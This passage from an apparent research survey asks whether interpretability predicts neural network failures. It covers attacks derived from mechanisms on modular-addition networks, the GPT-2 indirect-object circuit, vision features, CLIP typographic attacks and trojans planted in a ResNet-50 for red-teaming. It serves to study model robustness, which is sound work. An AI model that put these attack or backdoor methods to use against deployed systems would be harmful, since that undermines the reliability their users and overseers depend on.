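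More recent work suggests that a network can become more robust without a clear change in such features. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a ViT on blurred or noisy pictures. Despite the title, these are common corruptions, not changes chosen to fool the network. Fine-tuning with the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. They then trained autoencoders on the next-to-last layer and measured the similarity between each picture's features and those of its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning.

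Other measurements did change. The fine-tuned networks identified the right class in earlier layers and distributed their attention differently across the picture. The improvement may therefore come from layers before the one the autoencoders described, or from a change in how the network uses largely unchanged features. Comparing the two networks by this similarity alone would have missed a gain of ten percentage points. The same may not hold for training against real attacks, since even the gain on blurred pictures did not carry over to noisy ones.

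An analyst could use such features to make an advance prediction by repeating the test of $r$ inside the network. She would calculate, from the overlaps between directions in an autoencoder's dictionary, which other features an attack on one feature should activate, and record the list before attacking. She should also make the forecast with an untrained dictionary, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If the forecast works equally well with random directions, its success does not depend on the features the network has learned.

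## Networks whose algorithm has been reverse-engineered

For a few networks, researchers have worked out the algorithm as well as the features it uses. If knowing a network's mechanism can help predict its failures, it should do so for these networks. Two cases allow a direct test: small networks that do modular addition (adding numbers around a clock face), and a language model that predicts which of two people in a sentence receives something.

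### Addition by angles

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed modulus $P$, as hours do on a clock. With $P = 12$, $5 + 9 = 2$. A network trained on this task receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and scores each of the $P$ possible answers.

Such networks learn to treat numbers as angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/P$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It can then add two angles with the identity

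$$\cos(A + B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

and a similar one for the sine. Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score that depends on how well its own angle matches the total. In an idealised network,

$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(\omega_k (a + b - c)\big),$$

where the sum covers the frequencies that the network uses. For the right answer, every cosine is 1.

For $5 + 9$ with $P = 12$, the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is 30 degrees, so 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the angle of 2. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbour 3 scores $\cos 30° = 0.87$, so the lead is only 0.13. At frequency 5, each unit is 150 degrees, so neighbouring numbers lie far apart, and 3 scores $-0.87$ while the right answer again scores 1. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer has a total score of 2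 and its neighbour 3 has a total score of 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, which score 1 each, so the lead has grown to 1.

Real networks use a few frequencies. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) lists five for one transformer: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With these five and a modulus of 113, the formula gives the right answer a score of 5. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 too high or too low and get about 2.6.

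Researchers still disagree about the middle of the computation. In the "Clock" account, the network computes the sum of the two angles directly. In the "Pizza" account, it treats the angles as arrows of length one and adds the arrows. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied networks of several designs with a modulus of 59 and found that the first layer of neurons holds either the sum of the two arrows or the two angles side by side. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

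This matters for predicting failures because the arrow sum has length $2\,|\cos((\omega_k a - \omega_k b)/2)|$, which is zero when the two angles are opposite. A network that relies on this sum should have the weakest signal, and fail first, on pairs of numbers whose angles are nearly opposite at most of the frequencies. In the Clock, the signal is equally strong for every pair. In three of the four designs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared, the neurons responded more weakly as the two numbers moved apart, once the researchers had reordered the numbers to suit the frequency. In the fourth, which holds the two angles side by side, the response was nearly the same for every pair. Predicting the form of an attack doesn't require settling this dispute, however, because in every account the network represents its inputs as angles at a few frequencies.

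### Attacks on the angles

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their paper on interference, describes attacks on a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The network turns each number into a list of 100 values, joins the two lists and passes them through three layers of neurons. It answers every test pair correctly and uses about seven frequencies. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine direction, so each number has about fourteen feature directions, which the network keeps perpendicular in the 100 available dimensions. The network therefore has no superposition, so any successful attack on it would show that vulnerability does not require superposition, even though superposition is enough to cause it.

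The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's own position. Stevinson and colleagues used PGD to make small changes to the entries for $a$ and left $b$ unchanged. The altered input is a blend of numbers, such as a full 0 with traces of all the others, so the "correct answer" can only mean the answer for the number that dominates the blend.

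The algorithm implies what an efficient attack should look like. A change $\delta$ to the entries shifts the stored cosine at frequency $k$ by

$$\sum_j \delta_j \cos(\omega_k j).$$

Suppose the attacker sets $\delta_j = \eta \cos(\omega_k j)$, a wave across the 113 entries. Every term in the sum is then positive or zero, and the total is $\eta P/2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, each entry changes by at most 0.01, but the cosine shifts by 0.57. A wave at any other frequency does not change this cosine, because its positive and negative terms cancel. Attacks should therefore consist of waves at the frequencies the network uses.

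PGD's successful changes did consist mainly of such waves. As in the toy networks, some of this agreement follows from how PGD works. The gradient passes backwards through the matrix that encodes the numbers, so it can contain only the frequencies in that matrix. The result confirms that the encoding holds little besides the key frequencies, but it would be the same even if the account of the later layers were wrong.

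Building a successful attack from the algorithm alone is harder. Stevinson and colleagues built perturbations by combining waves at the network's frequencies, without using gradients, and measured how large a perturbation had to be before the network got $0 + 0$ wrong.

| Change to the input | Size needed |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.17 |
| Waves at the network's frequencies | 0.22 |
| One entry only | 0.97 |
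| Random noise | 2.04 |
| The same change to every entry | 6.20 |

The waves needed a change about 1.3 times as large as PGD's and less than a quarter as large as the best single-entry change. The algorithm also explains the last row, because a cosine sums to zero over a full cycle, so an equal change to every entry cancels out at every frequency. The definitions in the appendix suggest that the last two rows give a size per entry rather than an $\ell_2$ length, which would make those changes even larger. But the comparison covers only one of the 12,769 sums the network can do, and it lacks the most useful baseline, a single gradient step.

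For the idealised network, we can go further and work out the required size on paper. Let $M$ be the right answer's lead over a rival that is $d$ away:

$$M = \sum_k \big(1 - \cos(\omega_k d)\big).$$

At each frequency, the gradient of this lead with respect to the entries for $a$ is the difference between two waves, and its squared length is $P(1 - \cos(\omega_k d))$. The whole gradient therefore has length $\sqrt{PM}$, and the smallest $\ell_2$ change that closes the lead is

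$$\varepsilon = \frac{M}{\sqrt{PM}} = \sqrt{\frac{M}{P}}.$$

With the five frequencies listed above, the closest rival is 16 away and $M$ is about 2.4, so the formula gives 0.15. The formula therefore predicts the size of the change and the wrong answer for every pair of numbers from the list of frequencies alone. For the network with about seven frequencies, PGD's 0.17 corresponds to a lead of 3.3. The closest rival would then score 3.7 out of 7, nearly the same proportion as 2.6 out of 5. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because it rests on one sum and the formula gives every frequency equal weight, which a trained network may not do.

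None of the attacks transferred to networks with different frequencies, such as those trained from other random starting weights. This too follows from the cancelling waves. If each network's seven frequencies were random picks from the 56 available, two networks would share about one on average. Stevinson and colleagues explain that corrupting one frequency is not enough to change the output, because the others still favour the right answer.

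*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 ICML workshop study, develops the same idea into predictions. The researchers split each change into a part that turns the angle and a part that alters the arrow's length, and predicted that efficient attacks would target the frequencies the network uses. The changes PGD found did concentrate on those frequencies, and attacks restricted to them were competitive with white-box PGD. The overlap between two networks' frequencies, which an analyst can check before attacking either network, predicted how well attacks transferred between them.

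The study also predicts that adversarial training makes a network more robust by broadening its set of frequencies. The formula for $\varepsilon$ shows why more frequencies would help. In the example with $P = 12$, the smallest successful change is 0.11 with one frequency and 0.29 with two. If a network with $P = 113$ used all 56 frequencies equally, the smallest successful change would be 0.71. This is half the distance between two one-hot vectors, and no network can do better for every number, because an input beyond the midpoint is closer to another number. But each frequency occupies two dimensions, so a 100-dimensional encoding has room for only 50. The study therefore links the broadening to a trade-off between capacity and robustness. This prediction depends on the mechanism more than the study's others do, because it could not be derived from an existing network's gradients.

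As another defence, Stevinson and colleagues retrained their network with a method that makes its robustness provable. They report that robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.002 rose from 0% to 96%. The appendix calls these figures verified accuracy, which counts only inputs that the method can prove safe, so 0% need not mean that attacks broke every input. A change of 0.002 to each of 113 entries has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.021, an eighth of what PGD needed on $0 + 0$. Part of the gain may therefore come from the network becoming easier to verify rather than more robust. PGD needed larger changes to fool the retrained network, but these still worked by corrupting the same frequencies.

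### A circuit for finding the right name

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because the task has an exact solution and the network does nothing else. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, is a harder case. At each position in a text, an attention head selects earlier words and copies information from them to that position.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences that mention two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the answer to 26 attention heads, which they describe as carrying out a simple algorithm: find all the names, drop any that is repeated, and output the one that remains.

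At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads use this record to make the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The inhibition heads pass on two signals, the name to avoid and the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues found that the position signal matters more.

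The score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" measures the model's preference and equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

The algorithm has an obvious weakness when a passage repeats both names, because step two then drops both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote passages with an extra sentence in the middle. In one, John and Mary go to the store, then "Mary had a good day", and then John gives somebody a bottle of milk. The added sentence repeats Mary's name without changing who receives the milk. As a control, they wrote the same sentence about John instead, so that Mary, the correct answer, was still named only once.

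| Sentences | Average lead of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence disrupts the model's answer. It is also evidence against what someone who didn't know the circuit might naturally guess, that a model is more likely to output a name the more often the name has appeared. If that were true, the extra "Mary" should have helped.

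The researchers also had the circuit before they wrote the sentences, as an advance prediction requires, and one of them came up with the sentences after about an hour of thought. But they predicted only the kind of change and the direction of its effect. Taken literally, the algorithm cannot choose between two repeated names, yet the model still ranked the right one higher in about 77% of the passages. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

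### When the predicted failure does not occur

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same weak point to test the algorithm. They reasoned that if GPT-2 small follows the three steps, it should be unable to complete sentences that repeat both names. With one extra mention of the right name, such as "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink, the model still ranked that name higher about 89% of the time. With two extra mentions, "Mary" occurs more often than "John", so a rule that dropped the most repeated name would produce the wrong answer. The model still scored the right name higher on average.

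They also ran the circuit on its own, switching off everything outside it by replacing the output of those parts with an average over other sentences. If the circuit explains the model, it should behave like the full model.

| Extra mentions of the right name | Lead in GPT-2 small | Lead in the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model's preference weakens with each extra mention, as the idea of dropping repeated names would suggest, but the circuit's preference hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the way researchers isolate a circuit. Wang and colleagues built theirs using sentences that repeated only the wrong name. The only route they kept into the duplicate-token heads starts from the second "John", because routes from other words had little effect on those sentences. In the isolated circuit, these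 heads therefore never detect that "Mary" has occurred twice, so the inhibition heads suppress only "John" and the circuit answers correctly.

Two descriptions of the same mechanism thus lead to opposite predictions. When both names are repeated, the model should fail according to the three-step algorithm but be almost unaffected according to the circuit. The model's actual performance lay in between, and the circuit's prediction became less accurate with the second extra mention. In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit the same head attends mainly to "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some additional connections from the extra words.

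The size of the effect also depends on the wording. An independent test in 2026 placed the second "Mary" in the name of a park, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and used an unrelated word in the control sentences, such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the right name's lead was only 0.23 smaller on average with "Mary Park" than with the control, and the model preferred the right name 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the controls.

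The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as they do to an ordinary repeated name, but the inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". So the model detected the repetition but largely did not act on it, and "drop any repeated name" is a poor description of the second step. The test was small and included no interventions, so it cannot establish what the inhibition heads respond to instead. A repeated name may matter more when it is the subject of its own sentence, as in "Mary had a good day". Someone forecasting from the three-step algorithm alone would have expected both kinds of repetition to do the same damage.

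### Searching for inputs that the circuit does not explain

The altered sentences fall outside the set on which Wang and colleagues developed their circuit. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for disagreements within the original tasks. They compared the circuit's output with the full model's on a large sample of inputs and examined the worst cases instead of the average. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

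$$D(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t) \log \frac{M(t)}{C(t)},$$

where $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next word $t$. It is zero when the two agree completely. If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of less than 1%.

They tested the published indirect-object, docstring and greater-than circuits. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a short computer program. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. For each task, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit.

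| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the indirect-object task, the worst cases often involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The three-step algorithm doesn't use the object being given, so nobody could have derived this weakness from it.

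The worst greater-than cases have a more regular cause, which is that they pair a late starting year with an early one in the replacement input. A starting year ending in 94 leaves five possible completions, while one ending in 01 leaves 98. If each probability distribution were uniform and the circuit followed the replacement input, the divergence would be $\log(98/5)$, about 3.0. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say this pattern could have been predicted, but they noticed it after looking at the worst cases.

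These searches find inputs on which the explanation fails, though the model itself may behave correctly on them. They help predict vulnerability only indirectly, by identifying inputs for which a forecast based on the circuit is unreliable. An attacker who knew about the circuit might start with those inputs.

The test is also stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used. They chose the circuit to preserve the difference between the model's logits for two names, while the divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible next words. The replacement inputs could also differ from the original in the object and the place, so information about the wrong object could enter the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend that choice of inputs, but it accounts for part of the large average divergence.

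However, the older measure can hide failures on individual sentences because it compares averages. Suppose the model's lead is 5 on one sentence and 2 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 5. The averages are equal, but the circuit misjudges both sentences. One later reviewer of Wang and colleagues' work noted that the circuit matches the model much less well if one takes the absolute gap on each sentence before averaging. Comparing only two names also misses some errors. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on ordinary sentences of this kind is 79.7%, far below 99.3%. This is probably because the paper counts an answer as right only if the model's next word is the correct name, and the model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still continue with some other word.

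### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues knew that a circuit can look right on ordinary inputs and still be incomplete, so they disabled all the name movers they had found to check whether there were others. They expected the model to lose its preference, but the lead fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not normally do this work, had taken over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A forecaster who knew only about the main name movers would have wrongly predicted that the lead would collapse.

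They then proposed a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average lead of the right name, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For any set of heads $K$ within the circuit, the incompleteness is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

the gap that remains when one removes $K$ from both. For example, a model may contain two separate routes to the answer, of which the analyst has found one. The known route reproduces the model's behaviour, so the circuit seems faithful. Removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model continues as before, and the gap becomes large.

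For random sets of heads, and for whole groups such as the name movers, the gap was small. When Wang and colleagues searched for the sets with the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation. The random tests had missed these sets, just as a weak attack can miss a network's errors.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup heads and the heads that write against the right name. On ordinary sentences, the simpler circuit's average lead for the right name was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. But removing heads at random showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete, so choosing a circuit by its fit to ordinary sentences would have favoured the worse one for forecasting.

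The parts of a network that a circuit omits can make a forecast wrong in either direction. The backup heads prevented a failure that an analyst would have predicted from the known heads. With repeated names, the omitted routes weakened a preference that the isolated circuit would have kept. An analyst with a partial circuit can still name a suspected weakness and test it with a few sentences, as Wang and colleagues did with the repeated name. But to forecast that an input is safe, she would have to bound the effect of everything the circuit omits, which proofs computed from the weights are meant to do.

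## Failures foreseen by reading individual neurons in vision models

An analyst can suspect a weakness in a network without knowing its whole algorithm. For example, if she finds that an image classifier uses the same feature to recognise a shark's mouth and the stitching on a baseball, she can predict that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale will make the classifier label the image "shark". She needs only a photo editor to test this.

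Several research groups have described what a neuron or feature responds to, looked for an association that should not matter to the class, built a natural-looking input that contains it, and run the network on that input. The change is large and visible, so no perturbation budget limits it. The original object, such as a whale, is still in the picture, so the correct answer stays the same.

### Baseballs, igloos and written labels

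The baseball example comes from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million training photographs through GoogLeNet, the network that mistook the panda for a gibbon. For each photograph, they recorded one layer's activations at one random spot as a list of numbers. A program placed these lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into cells and, for each cell, averaged the activations and computed a small picture that would produce that average. The atlas shows what the layer commonly represents, such as fur, water or lettering.

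The product $h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$ estimates how much a cell's activations $h$ contribute to the score $z_c$ of class $c$. The difference between two classes' values shows which class a cell favours. In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark's side resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

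Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer on about two photographs in five. The rate rose to about one in two with the best corner and size, but they chose these using the test results. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover up the original object. Pasting in unrelated objects would have been a stricter control, since any recognisable object may disrupt the network's classification more than noise does.

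Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the visual inspection with a search for logical formulas. They studied 512 neurons in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using pictures in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue". For each neuron $n$, they marked the pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and looked for the formula $L$ that best matched the marked area:

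$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in either area}}.$$

If the neuron's area has 1,000 pixels and the formula's has 1,200, with 200 shared, the score is 200/2,000, or 0.1. One neuron's formula was "(water or river) and not blue". This neuron contributes to the class "swimming hole", so making the water blue should reduce support for that class. When Mu and Andreas did this, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same data made the same mistake. The drop in support for "swimming hole" could be predicted from the formula, but the switch to "grotto" could not.

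Another neuron contributed to the "clean room" class and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's classification to "clean room". This worked reliably unless the igloo was too small, but it did not work on the other networks. In a third example, pasting an object into a picture of a street changed the classification to "fire escape", but success depended more on the object's size and position. Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate.

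CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, has neurons that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that responds to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Because these neurons respond to writing, the obvious attack is to write a misleading label on an object. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of three dollar signs. Writing the dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

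To measure how often such labels work, Goh and colleagues wrote each one at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success when the intended class became the top answer. They found three of the labels by looking through neurons:

- "trash" produced "waste container" on 95.4% of the photographs;
- "meow" produced "Siamese cat" on 46.5%;
- the dollar signs produced "piggy bank" on 36.4%.

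They found six other labels, including "pizza", "iPod" and "shark", by trying the names of the ImageNet classes. "Shark" produced "great white shark" on 62.2% of the photographs, more than two of the three labels that came from neurons achieved. Trying class names requires no knowledge of the network's internals, and for this weakness it worked about as well as reading neurons. It could not have produced "trash" or "meow", which are not class names, but somebody who knew only that CLIP can read might have guessed both, though the dollar signs are harder to guess.

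It is also unclear whether the neurons suggested the attack. The article's contributions list credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. He proposed attacks with written labels after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. The general prediction may therefore have come from CLIP's behaviour, while the neurons supplied particular words for the labels.

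### Describing a neuron's effect in words

These studies relied on people to notice a promising association. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated most of the process, including generating test images.

CLIP turns a picture into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of a dog". It chooses the class whose phrase vector is most similar, so the phrase vectors serve as readout vectors. Because pictures and phrases share one space, researchers can also compare a neuron's contribution to the picture's vector with the vectors of words.

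It is hard to isolate what one neuron adds. The neurons' direct contributions to the output are nearly constant across pictures. Deleting a neuron also reveals little, because others make up for the loss, much as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what they call the second-order effect, the part of a neuron's output that reaches the final vector through later attention heads. For neuron $n$ and picture $I$, it is

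$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n\big).$$

The sums run over the later layers $l'$, their attention heads $h$ and the patches $i$ into which CLIP divides the picture. The first bracket depends on the picture. It multiplies the neuron's activation on a patch, $p_i$, by the head's attention to that patch, $a_i^{l',h}$. The second bracket depends only on the weights. The head's matrix $W^{l',h}$ transforms the neuron's output direction $w_n$, and $P$ maps the result into the space CLIP uses for both pictures and phrases.

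In a 12-layer CLIP model, these effects mattered most in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that they could approximate each neuron's effect as a constant plus a single direction $r_n$, multiplied by a strength that depends on the picture. Using this approximation hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pictures, but in layer 9 the single direction explained only 48.2% of the variation in the effects. The variation it omits could still matter on unusual pictures.

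They then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of word vectors:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{n,j}\, t_j ,$$

where $t_j$ is CLIP's vector for word $j$, and all but a small number of the weights $\gamma_{n,j}$ are zero. The algorithm picks words one at a time from the 30,000 most common in English, each time choosing the one that best matches what remains of $r_n$. One neuron's list included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the pictures with the largest effects included both boats and cars. This check is necessary because the algorithm will produce a list of words for any direction, including a random one.

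Suppose the aim is to make CLIP call a picture of a dog a deer. The relevant direction is $v = t_{\text{deer}} - t_{\text{dog}}$, the difference between the two phrase vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 100 neurons whose directions were most strongly aligned with $v$ or its opposite, and gave each word the score

$$s_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_{n,j}\,(v \cdot r_n).$$

Suppose, for example, that one neuron writes towards "deer" with strength 0.5 and gives a word the weight 0.4, while another writes towards "dog" with strength 0.3 and gives the same word the weight −0.2. Strength towards "dog" counts as negative, so the word's score is $0.5 \times 0.4 + (-0.3)\times(-0.2) = 0.26$. A high score predicts that adding the thing the word names to a picture of a dog will push CLIP towards "deer".

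After removing synonyms of the wrong class, the researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model. It wrote picture descriptions that mentioned the true class and as many of the words as possible, but not the wrong class. An image generator made 100 pictures from ten of these descriptions, and the researchers removed by hand any picture that lacked the true object or contained the wrong one. CLIP then classified each picture as one of the two classes. The researchers repeated the experiment three times, and the table shows the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified.

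| True class → wrong class | Words from random neurons | Words from deletion effects | Words most similar to $v$ | Words from second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The most useful comparison is with the words most similar to $v$, because these can be found from CLIP's text vectors without examining any neurons. Over the five tasks, about 2 in 100 pictures from this simple method fooled CLIP, compared with about 10 in 100 from the method based on neurons, so knowledge of the neurons improved the forecast. The advantage is uncertain for birds and frogs, where the standard deviations over the three runs were 2.9 and 4.5.

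Even so, about nine pictures in ten did not fool CLIP. Some of these failures come from the tools, since the language model may leave out words and the image generator may leave out objects. If the count of 100 includes the pictures removed by hand, the success rate among suitable pictures is higher than the rate in the table. Other failures come from the theory. Gandelsman and colleagues note that they ignored neurons' effects on one another and on the attention patterns of later heads. A neuron that the words should activate may stay inactive when other things in the picture activate different neurons.

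For selected pictures, they also mapped which areas pushed CLIP towards the wrong class, and the added objects contributed most. This is good evidence that those errors happened for the predicted reason. They do not report whether higher-scoring words fooled CLIP more often, which would have tested the score itself rather than only the choice of 25 words.

### Planted flaws

Gandelsman and colleagues measured how often a predicted failure occurs, but they could not measure how many of CLIP's failures the method would have predicted, because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues solved this problem by putting flaws into a network themselves and testing whether interpretability tools helped people find them.

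They implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is an association, created during training, between a trigger and an unrelated answer. Casper and colleagues retrained the network for two passes over ImageNet after adding triggers to a small share of the pictures and changing their labels. There were three kinds of trigger, with four trojans of each:

- a pasted patch, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog";
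- a visual style applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin, which produces "ice cream";
- an object that occurs naturally in the picture, such as a fork, which produces "cicada".

Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that create images meant to reveal what makes a network give a chosen answer. For each trojan, each tool produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. Survey participants saw these ten and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The survey had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

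On average, no single tool let people identify the trigger more than half the time. Some correct answers would be lucky guesses, so even a score of 50% would mean that people recognised the trigger only about 43% of the time. Showing the images from all the tools together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool worked for the style triggers.

Casper and colleagues tested individual neurons in the next-to-last layer by doubling each one's activation on ordinary pictures. They selected the ten neurons that most increased the output for the trojan's target class, then computed an image that strongly activated each. These images helped people less than images computed directly for the class's output. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that many of the selected neurons respond to things unrelated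 to it. The selection may also have missed useful neurons, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger would have an activation of zero on ordinary pictures, and doubling zero changes nothing.

Three of the most successful tools worked by attacking the network. Two used an image generator to create patches that caused the chosen error. The third searched for natural pictures that the network represents much as it represents such patches, and kept those that fooled it best. These attacks revealed more failures than reading the neurons did, even though predicting failures from the mechanism is supposed to make such attacks unnecessary.

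The participants also had an easier task than a real analyst. They knew that a flaw existed and chose its trigger from eight options, and the tools were given the target class. Casper and colleagues add that implanted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. But they tested only 12 trojans and one way of presenting neurons. Word lists like those of Gandelsman and colleagues might have done better, which could be tested directly on planted flaws.

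The success rate of two in five that Carter and colleagues reported is respectable by the benchmark's standard. Casper and colleagues trained the network to give a planted answer in response to naturally occurring triggers, yet those triggers produced it on only 31% to 43% of pictures. An analyst can therefore be right about an association and still see it fail on most pictures.

### Counting the predictions that failed

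We cannot tell from one baseball's success rate how many other ideas the researchers tried first. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, of which Carter and colleagues present three: the whale and the shark, a snorkeller and a scuba diver, and a frying pan and a wok. They acknowledge that some comparisons reveal no useful patch and that some pictures in the atlas have no effect when added to a photograph, but they do not say how many.

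They did report a partial miss with the frying pan, where adding noodles was less effective at making the network answer "wok". They explain that the noodle pictures lay nearer the middle of the comparison, so noodles favoured "wok" only slightly. As reported, this explanation came after the result. If they had written it down beforehand, it would have been a good test, because it predicts how strong the effect should be.

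Only Casper and colleagues fixed the full list of targets in advance and reported results for all of them. Mu and Andreas write that they could construct adversarial examples for the neurons they highlight, whose formulas mix unrelated concepts or reflect spurious correlations, but they do not say how many they tried. Goh and colleagues do not report how many neuron-derived labels they tried before settling on three. Gandelsman and colleagues count every generated picture for their five pairs of classes, so readers can see most of the failed attempts, but they do not explain how they chose those five from the dataset's 90 ordered pairs. They also show a stop sign that CLIP misclassifies as a yield sign, but they give no success rate for it.

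Selective reporting matters because a researcher who tries enough combinations will find some that work by luck. If one unrelated object in 20 changed a network's answer, a search through 100 neurons would produce about five convincing examples by chance. In all of these studies, the researchers could guard against this with their existing tools. They could rank all the candidate associations by predicted strength, test a random sample from the whole list, and check whether the success rate falls with predicted strength.

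Even a complete list of readable associations would omit much of what a network does. Mu and Andreas described the 512 scene-recognition neurons with formulas of up to ten concepts, but the average overlap score was only 0.099. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that such formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. Lower activations can have a different meaning. For example, Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that responds most strongly to East African flags and country names. Its medium activations are much more common and mostly reflect people's ethnicity.

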